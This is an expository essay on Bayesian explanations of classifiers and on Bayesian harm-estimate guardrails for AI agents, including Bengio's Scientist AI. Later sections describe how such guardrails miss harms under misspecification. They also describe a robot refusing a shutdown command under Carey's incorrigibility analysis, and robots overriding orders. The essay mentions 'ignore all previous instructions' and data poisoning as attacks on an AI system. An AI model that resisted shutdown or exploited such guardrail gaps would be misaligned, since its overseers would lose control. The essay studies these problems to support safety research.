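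Compilation can take a lot of time and memory. For naive Bayes with n binary features, the number of nodes can grow in proportion to $2^{n/2}$. For tree-shaped networks with hidden variables, Shih and colleagues prove a bound of $2^{3n/4}$, where n counts all the variables. They also prove that compiling even naive Bayes into this kind of diagram is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

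Finding just one explanation of a naive Bayes decision doesn't require this much computation. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that sorts the features by how much each could lower the total if it took its worst value. For the student with four strengths, the amounts are 5.57 for grades, 5.38 for work experience, 2.23 for a first application and 1.33 for the exam. With every feature at its worst, the total would be −8.68. Fixing grades and work experience at their actual values recovers 10.94, which is enough to keep the total positive, so these two features form the smallest sufficient set. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

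General networks still require compilation. The method in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) solved 492 of 554 test problems within four hours each, while the previous method solved 166. On one problem with 22 binary features, it cut the time from almost seven hours to 30 seconds. Its worst-case time is still exponential in a measure of how densely the network is connected.

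Their method also handles more than two labels, so a person can ask more specific "what if" questions. In their example, a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate is diagnosed with disease type 2. Normal blood pressure alone would change the diagnosis to type 1. For a diagnosis of type 0, at least two findings would have to differ, such as normal blood pressure and a negative scan.

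A compiled diagram explains decisions but not probabilities. In the admissions example, any base rate from 25% to 50% gives the same decisions, but the probability for the applicant in the table ranges from 55% to 79%. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives an example where the prior can move between 0.684 and 0.970 without changing any decision. A user who changes the threshold may need a new diagram.

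### True of the model, false of the world

All these explanations describe the model, so they are only as good as its assumptions. The earlier naive Bayes classifier counts one test result four times and gives a probability of 94% when the true one is 37.5%. Its explanation shows four separate contributions of +1.10 from the copies and one of −1.61 from the contrary feature. If the test is equally reliable for both labels, any three of the four copies are sufficient for the positive label, whatever the other features are. The explanation describes the classifier correctly, but the negative label is the better choice.

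The sufficient set also depends on cases that cannot occur, in which one copy of the result is positive and another negative. A user who looks only at the list of contributions might be reassured that four results agree. The graph is more helpful because someone who knows where the data come from can see that it is missing arrows between the copies.

Similar errors can arise when the explanation uses its own model. For classifiers that don't compute likelihoods, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the naive Bayes assumption. They tested how well this works when the assumption is right, but did not measure the error when it is wrong. In that case, the explanation could misdescribe even the classifier.

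An arrow in a Bayesian network also need not represent a cause. In the admissions classifier, the arrows run from admission to work experience and grades, although the university's decision cannot cause what a student did earlier. With two variables, an arrow in either direction can represent the same joint distribution, since P(y)P(x | y) = P(x)P(y | x). Reading an arrow as a cause therefore requires knowledge from outside the data, such as an experiment or the order of events.

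"What if" explanations, which show how a different input would have changed an AI system's prediction, can mislead people about causes in the real world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found across two experiments with 364 participants in total that seeing these explanations made people more likely to regard the changed feature as a real-world cause. Telling participants that such systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal, weakened the effect.

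### Distributions over network weights

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights, but individual weights have no set meaning, and their separate distributions can be misleading. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of 20 units has 20!, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, equivalent arrangements. With the usual prior, the exact posterior gives all of these the same density. Every unit in the layer therefore has the same distribution, whatever each one does in a particular network. A weight can also look very uncertain when the predictions are not.

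The predictions are easier to interpret. Suppose the average probability for an image is 50%. If every sampled network gives about 50%, the image is ambiguous under all of them. If half give 1% and half give 99%, the data do not determine which networks are right, and more training data might help. This distinction helps a person decide what to do with a case, but it does not show which part of the image made the predictions differ.

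### Bayesian models over named concepts

A concept bottleneck model lets a neural network handle the raw input but makes the final decision from a short list of concepts that people can name, such as whether a bird has a grey breast. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, put a posterior over which concepts belong on the list. Their method, BC-LLM, uses a large language model to suggest concepts and to check each case for them. A logistic regression then predicts the label. The search has five steps:

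1. Start with a few concepts, and remove one of them.
2. Summarise which phrases best predict the label in a random part of the data, such as half, given the remaining concepts.
3. Show this summary to the language model, ask it for possible replacements, and have it check every case for them.
4. Compare how well the old and new lists predict the rest of the data. In the simplest version, accept the new list with probability

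$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(\text{remaining labels}\mid\text{first part, new list})}{p(\text{remaining labels}\mid\text{first part, old list})}\right\}.$$

5. Repeat for every concept over several rounds, keep the list after each step, and average the predictions of all the lists.

The method thus compares a bad suggestion from the language model with alternatives on data that was not used to generate it. The share of lists that contain a concept estimates the probability the method assigns to the concept belonging there. These estimates are rough because the experiments used only five rounds, which gives at most 20 lists with four concepts.

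Feng and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the long-run distribution concentrates on the lists with the lowest expected log loss as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions do not follow any consistent prior. They describe this as convergence to the correct concepts, which is accurate only if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the distribution concentrates on the lists closest to the truth in KL divergence, and these may contain proxies for the concepts that really matter.

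The method was tested on 37 tasks, each requiring it to distinguish the species within one bird family. The comparison included ResNet, an ordinary image network with a retrained final layer. The last column shows how spread out the probabilities were for a species missing from the training data, and more spread is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Spread on an unknown species |
|---|---|---|---|
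| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 0.428 | 0.865 |
| ResNet | 66.4% | 0.457 | 0.914 |
| Concepts from people | 65.8% | 0.499 | 0.758 |
| Concepts from a language model, chosen once | 64.0% | 0.452 | 0.663 |

The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap widely, so the results suggest that using readable concepts loses little accuracy here, but they don't suggest that BC-LLM is better than ResNet. The training sets were also small, which put ResNet at a disadvantage.

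A hospital then used BC-LLM to add four concepts from doctors' notes to a model that predicts whether heart failure patients will return. On 500 test patients, the AUC, which is the chance that a patient who returns has a higher predicted risk than one who does not, rose from 0.60 to 0.64, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.70 around the new figure. Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods. They also thought some concepts suggested possible interventions, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. The model's predictions are not evidence that more appointments would keep patients out of hospital, and the ratings do not measure whether clinicians would make better decisions with the model.

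The named concepts are only informative if the model detects them properly. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a model's label probabilities can be well calibrated while its explanations are unreliable, because it detects the concepts from spurious cues. Several methods try to measure this uncertainty:

- Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, give each concept a range of probabilities. They separate disagreement among several detectors, which calls for more data, from ambiguity in the input, which calls for human review.
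- *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable a language model's concept labels are and takes this into account in training.
- *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes work by Park and co-authors in which a small subset of the concepts accounted for much of the damage from noisy labels, so checking those few may be worthwhile.

### Readability and fit

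A model can improve without becoming harder to read. Merging the four copies of the test result corrects the probability and shortens the explanation. Adding the squared hormone reading fixes the straight-line model, and a user can still read the result as a three-row table.

Dependence between features is harder to deal with, because the user has to know the values of other features to understand one feature's contribution. In naive Bayes, a binary feature has two possible contributions, one for each value. If it depends on one other binary feature, it has four, and if it depends on three others, it has 16. Concept models can also become harder to understand when they are made more accurate. A soft score for "grey breast" might be 0.2 when the bird has a blue one, which can improve accuracy by passing on extra information about the species. But the score then no longer means what its name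 suggests, and a person can't easily check or correct it. Feng and colleagues therefore mostly use yes-or-no answers, and they designed their method for models with no more than about 20 concepts.

Logistic regression is a reasonable compromise in some cases, because it keeps the simple sum but fits all the weights together. With the four copies, it learns a total contribution of +1.10 and gives the correct probability of 37.5% when the contrary feature is present. But the data determine only this total, so one copy could have all of it or each could have a quarter, and every prediction would be the same. A posterior over the weights would show this, because each weight would be very uncertain but their sum would not.

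## Bayesian harm estimates as an AI safeguard

Some AI safety researchers want to use a probabilistic classifier to supervise an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, the classifier estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a guardrail program blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Under the usual rule of minimizing expected loss, the threshold is 5% if allowing a harmful action is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

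Several theories of how the world works may fit the data equally well but give different probabilities that a new action will cause harm. Suppose ten theories are equally plausible. Nine give the action a 1% chance of causing harm, and the tenth gives it 90%. The posterior predictive probability is 9.9%, but if the tenth theory is true, the real probability is about nine times as high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for an estimate that is at least as high as the true probability. The highest figure from any theory would meet that requirement, but almost every action is dangerous according to some far-fetched theory, so their estimates also take account of how probable each theory is.

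### The cautious theory

Their first result has four premises:

1. The set of theories is countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it contains the true theory τ\*.
2. The prior gives τ\* a positive probability.
3. The observations are independent draws from τ\*, and no two theories describe the same distribution.
4. Every theory gives a probability of harm for any action in any context x.

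Under the first three premises, the posterior probability of τ\* approaches 1, so after some number of observations τ\* is more probable than any other theory. The guardrail then uses the "cautious" theory, which has the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D).$$

Once τ\* is in the lead,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tilde\tau,D).$$

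The product is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for τ\*. Since $\tilde\tau$ cannot have a higher posterior probability than τ\*, its harm probability must be at least as high as that of τ\*.

While the true theory τ\* still has a low posterior probability, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose τ\* has a posterior probability of 5% and gives the action a 90% chance of harm, while a rival has 95% and gives it 10%. The products of posterior and harm probability are 0.045 and 0.095, so the guardrail uses the rival's figure of 10%. The theorem implies that such errors eventually stop, but it doesn't give the number of observations needed, which depends on how quickly the data distinguish the theories.

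### When the data depend on one another

The third premise, independence, rarely holds for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Without independence, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. For example, if two theories disagree about the first observation but agree about all later ones, only the first observation changes their relative posterior probabilities.

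Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result that does not require independent data. If the data come from the true theory τ\*, the expected value of the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises as data accumulate. So for any δ, the probability that the posterior of τ\* ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. With a prior of 10% and δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior of τ\* never falls below 0.5%.

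The guardrail can therefore keep a set of theories that is very likely to include the true one, τ\*. It sorts the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of τ\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, τ\* stays in the set at all times. While τ\* is in the set, the highest harm probability under any theory in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability.

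Suppose α is 0.4% and five theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%. The set contains the first four. If the fourth gives an action a 70% chance of harm, the estimate is 70%, even though that theory has a posterior probability of only 0.9%.

To choose α, the user needs a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory without knowing which theory is true. A very small α is safer but keeps more theories in the set, so the guardrail blocks more actions. The alternative needs less computation because it avoids constructing the set. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the prior of τ\*. In the example with a prior of 10%, this multiplies the product by 200. A theory with a posterior of 60% and a harm probability of 2% would then give an upper limit of 240%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%.

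The set also helps when a sensor is used to measure harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough α, the set is very likely to contain both. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

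### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. The agent can see each action's ten binary features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn reward, and an action's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The limit is close to the best action's average reward, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

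The agent starts with equal probability on all 1,024 possible lists and updates after each reward. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes for several blocking thresholds:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior predictive | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
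| Set of theories, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
| Set of theories, α near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, so frequent explosions |
| Single cautious theory | About as conservative as the set with a small α |

A high threshold isn't safe over many steps, even when the probabilities of harm are the true ones. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes will have one within 25 steps.

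With medium values of α, the set performed much like the posterior predictive, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With a large α, the estimate was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. So the experiment doesn't show that the bounds balance safety and reward better than ordinary Bayesian averaging. The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the second premise held in every episode.

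### If the true theory is missing

All these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior probability, so a safeguard based on them depends on realisability. Bengio and colleagues remark that when the true theory is absent, the result for independent data can be adapted by substituting the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. The combined posterior probability of these theories would then approach 1.

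This is correct by the law of large numbers if there are finitely many theories and the divergences are finite. If there are infinitely many theories, even countably many, further conditions are needed. Grünwald and Langford's posterior stays away from the nearest hypothesis forever, even if only a countable set of noise rates is allowed. There may also be no nearest theory. For example, if a coin is fair and the candidate theories give heads probabilities of 1/2 + 1/3, 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/5 and so on, the next candidate is always closer to the truth.

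Suppose the posterior does concentrate on the nearest theory. The bound then limits the harm probability under that theory, which may be far below the true one. Consider two theories and a context that makes up 0.1% of cases:

| | Harm rate in ordinary cases | Harm rate in the rare context | Mean KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| Theory A | 1% | 1% | 0.0016 nats |
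| Theory B | 1.766% | 50% | 0.0020 nats |

Theory A's error adds 1.61 nats of loss per case in the rare context, but only 0.0016 per case overall. Theory B is slightly too cautious in ordinary cases, which adds more loss in total because there are so many of them. After 100,000 cases, A's expected lead is about 39 nats, or odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1. Chance variation is about 33 nats at this sample size, so B would still be ahead in roughly one sample in eight. After a million cases, A would lead in practically every sample.

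The cautious theory is then A, and the bound gives a harm probability of about 1% in the rare context, although the true probability is 50%. At a threshold of 5%, the guardrail allows these actions. Over the next 100,000 cases, it would allow about 100 such actions, and about 50 would cause harm. Theory B would have led to the right decision in every case.

The method for dependent data offers little protection here, because its guarantee that a theory's posterior won't fall too far applies only to the true theory. B would stay in the set only if α were below about 10⁻¹⁷, and with more data α would have to be even smaller.

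Adding the true theory would solve the problem quickly. Even if its prior probability were a billion times smaller than A's, its posterior probability would be expected to exceed A's after about 13,000 cases, only 13 of them in the rare context.

An overall calibration check could easily miss the error, because A's 1% is close to the overall frequency of 1.05%. To catch it, someone would have to think to check the rare context separately.

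### Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea into a full system design called Scientist AI. It is the main project of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded. The researchers worry that training AI systems to imitate people and win users' approval can give the systems goals nobody intended. They propose instead a predictor that estimates the probability of statements and has no stake in the consequences of its estimates.

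The predictor Q approximates a Bayesian posterior $P_n$ over statements in natural language, mathematics and code, given n observations. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean close to that posterior. An honest answer depends on the prior, the set of models and the data, but not on the effects it might have. It can still be false. They write that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification", and that too little data or a bad prior can also make it wrong.

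Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest:

- The training data distinguish facts from claims. A direct measurement or a proven theorem appears as a fact. Most other text appears as a record that a certain source made a certain statement. The predictor then has to estimate whether the statement is true, as one possible explanation of why the source made it.
- Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. It may learn to predict those consequences, but nobody selects one version over another because its answers led to better results in the world.

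A program separate from the predictor decides whether to release an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the program withholds the answer. The actual rule compares the probability of harm if the answer is released with the probability if no answer is given, and measures the difference in log odds. By this measure, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% (2.3) is larger than a rise from 20% to 30% (0.5).

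### Explanation traces

The predictor can answer a question directly or use an "Explainer", a second model that generates relevant statements. With the Explainer, the predictor estimates the probability of each statement and of the answer given those statements, then averages the results over several sets of statements. The user can see the statements as an explanation trace.

For example, the question may be whether mixing two chemicals will release a toxic gas. The Explainer suggests the statement "they react at room temperature", and the predictor gives it a probability of 60%. If the predictor then gives a 45% chance of toxic gas when they react and 1% when they don't, the answer is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 27%. A chemist who knows the two chemicals always react at room temperature can correct the answer to 45%.

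Such a trace is similar to a small Bayesian network with named variables. A person can check its individual steps, but a mistaken posterior can still produce a coherent trace. If no candidate theory predicts the danger in a rare context, the probabilities in the trace can be fully consistent with each other and still support a harm estimate of 1%.

### What the safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues give two safety results. In the simpler one, if the predictor converges to the posterior as computation grows without bound, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable, then the trained system's risk is also acceptable in the limit.

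The second condition is an assumption, and blocking each risky answer separately doesn't guarantee it. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is below the threshold for a single answer. If the effects add up, the log odds rise by 10, which raises the probability from one in a million to about 2%.

The main theorem covers every stage of training. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The theorem compares predictors with about the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the networks are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share. Then

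$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C\,R.$$

If at most one random predictor in 10¹² is dangerous at any level of loss, and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a billion. These figures are illustrative, because neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot seriously harms the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and one underlying mistake could cause all the errors. For example, if a predictor has a 1% chance of failing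 to recognise a certain form of manipulation, the probability of all 10,000 errors may be closer to 1%. They acknowledge that R could be much larger if dangerous errors tend to occur together. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors at the levels of loss that training reaches, because finding many of them would show that R is not small.

They argue that C is small because training does not reward causing harm. The share of dangerous predictors could increase only through an accidental connection between danger and something that training does reward. This is plausible, but they present it as an assumption. They suggest testing whether gradients or other information available during training can predict which of the predictors with similar losses are dangerous. If they can, C could be large.

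The theorem also measures harm by the posterior rather than by actual outcomes. In the rare-context example, suppose the posterior has settled on theory A and the system allows ten actions. Under A, the probability of at least one harmful outcome is 9.6%, but the true probability is 99.9%. If 9.6% is an acceptable risk, this predictor doesn't count as dangerous under the theorem, because its probabilities match the posterior exactly.

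Bengio and colleagues connect the posterior with the real world by requiring that at least one candidate causal model is correct and that every candidate has a positive prior probability. They justify this on the grounds that their language can express any known scientific theory. This makes realisability more plausible than it is for a small statistical model. But their prior also strongly favours short descriptions. If the correct theory needs 1,000 more bits than theory A, its prior is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 693 nats. If it gains 0.0016 nats on A per case, it would need about 430,000 cases to overtake A. A trained network also only approximates the posterior, so it might not find the correct theory even when the exact posterior would favour it.

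### Objections and replies

A well-known objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) replies that his design doesn't fully solve it. The predictor's answers may omit something it could deduce, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be correct. If it has no confident answer about whether an action is harmful, the guardrail can block the action.

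This reply works best for statements that the data can settle. Future harm is uncertain, so Bengio proposes asking a question about the posterior that has a definite answer, such as whether the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%. But when theory A dominates, the predictor can also correctly assign high confidence to the statement that the posterior probability of harm in the rare context is below 2%, even though the actions would cause harm half the time.

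A related objection is that internal representations that cannot be put into words might never appear in the explanation traces. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but argue that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it caused many coordinated errors, and that their theorem makes such errors unlikely. Their reply therefore depends on the same unmeasured quantities, C and R.

When an audience member at the talk asked which part of the plan was most likely to be difficult, Bengio named the meaning of the unobserved variables. The predictor learns what "X is true" means mainly from its role in explaining other statements, and he could not completely rule out that the meaning would drift. He suggested tests that compare the predictor's use of language with that of an ordinary language model. According to the 2026 paper, a wrong meaning should also explain the data less well across different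 sources and languages. This helps with large errors, but a meaning that is wrong only in rare contexts would explain the data almost as well as the right one, much like theory A.

Another questioner raised data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the training data. Bengio replied that uncertain material enters the data only as a record of what someone said. Similarly, LawZero says the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as words someone wrote, not as a command. This should make simple attacks harder, but Bengio and colleagues say it doesn't rule out attacks on the program that sorts facts from claims, or attacks that systematically distort the data.

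Critics may also doubt that a system without goals could be useful, since scientific work involves choosing experiments and using tools. Bengio and colleagues would leave these choices to people or to separate programs with explicit rules. Some of the risk may then come from those programs, whose safety the paper leaves to future work.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim applies to training the predictor, where moving closer to the posterior improves both. A guardrail still has to trade safety against usefulness, as the exploding bandit showed. The release also says the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Theory A's estimate of 1% would be an honest mistake.

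### Learning what people want from a wrong model

A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. When an audience member asked who would decide what is right and wrong, Bengio said that society should, preferably democratically. But people can't write down every case in advance, so an AI system may have to infer some of their preferences from what they say and do. This inference needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that model may also be wrong.

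Steinhardt and Evans discussed the problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from their actions. If someone drives past a cheap petrol station because she doesn't know about it, a model built on the assumption that she does may imply that she prefers expensive petrol. The model could predict her route correctly every day and still give bad advice about where to buy petrol. Steinhardt and Evans warned that accurate predictions of behaviour do not guarantee correct conclusions about values, especially in new situations.

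A wrong model can also lead a robot to override sensible orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and co-authors showed that a robot that infers people's preferences can do better than one that always obeys, if people sometimes give mistaken orders. This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something that people care about. For example, if the model includes only travel time, an order to take the long way round because the floor is wet looks like a mistake. Milli and co-authors concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience.

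Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) applied the same concern to shutdown commands. A robot that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to obey such a command, because the command is evidence that its current action is harmful. But this works only if the robot's model includes the possibility that the action is harmful. Suppose every hypothesis in the model assigns continuing a value of either 1 or 2 units and shutting down a value of 0. No command can lower the expected value of continuing below 1, so the robot continues.

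Suppose there is also a third candidate, with a prior of 1%, under which continuing is worth −10, and the other two share the remaining 99% equally. If people order a shutdown 95% of the time when the action is harmful and 5% of the time otherwise, the command raises the probability of harm from 1% to 16%. The expected value of continuing falls from 1.4 to −0.4, so the robot shuts down. Carey argued for systems that would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module, verified by people, is correct.

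In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and co-authors had a robot arm estimate how well any of its hypotheses explained a person's behaviour. If none explained it well, the arm gave that behaviour less weight. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. One predicts that a person will choose the left option 90% of the time, the other predicts the right option 90% of the time, and the person chooses left in six of ten cases for a reason neither hypothesis includes. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives odds of 81 to 1 for the first hypothesis. If the robot lowers both figures from 90% to 60%, the odds are only 2.25 to 1.

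This resembles using a learning rate w below 1. It prevents false confidence but does not reveal what the person wants, so the robot still needs a safe way to act when no hypothesis fits, such as asking for help. The approach works only when the person's behaviour is improbable under every hypothesis. It would not detect the mistake about the petrol station, because the wrong model predicts the driver's route perfectly.

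### Infra-Bayesianism

Another response is to allow partial theories, which leave some things open. Bengio and colleagues mention them as a possible way to avoid giving positive prior probability to a single complete and correct model. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making with such hypotheses.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent may observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a convex set of such distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. The agent prefers the course of action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. For example, a hypothesis may specify that every even-numbered digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits unspecified. An agent can learn and use this pattern even if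 the other digits are too complex to model.

In the rare-context example, a partial hypothesis could set the harm rate at 1% in ordinary cases and allow any rate from 0% to 100% in the rare context. The true rates fit this hypothesis, although neither theory A nor theory B is true. The worst-case harm rate in the rare context is 100%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block actions in that context and allow ordinary ones.

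If an agent updates each distribution in such a set separately and then judges plans by the worst one, it may abandon a plan that was best by its own standard before the observation. Kosoy and Appel's update rule avoids this by also tracking what the plan would have achieved if the agent had observed something else.

Realisability becomes a weaker requirement, because the true distribution only has to belong to one of the sets. If the agent can learn which set that is, it can eventually do about as well as the best plan for that set's worst case. The guarantee is weak if the set is too broad. A set that allowed any harm rate everywhere would contain the truth, but the guardrail would block every action. If the set allowed only rates between 0% and 3% in the rare context, it would exclude the truth, and the guardrail would make the same mistake as theory A. Someone therefore has to know which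 parts of a theory to leave open. Most of the work so far is mathematical, including bounds that Appel and Kosoy published in 2025 on how much an agent loses while it learns.
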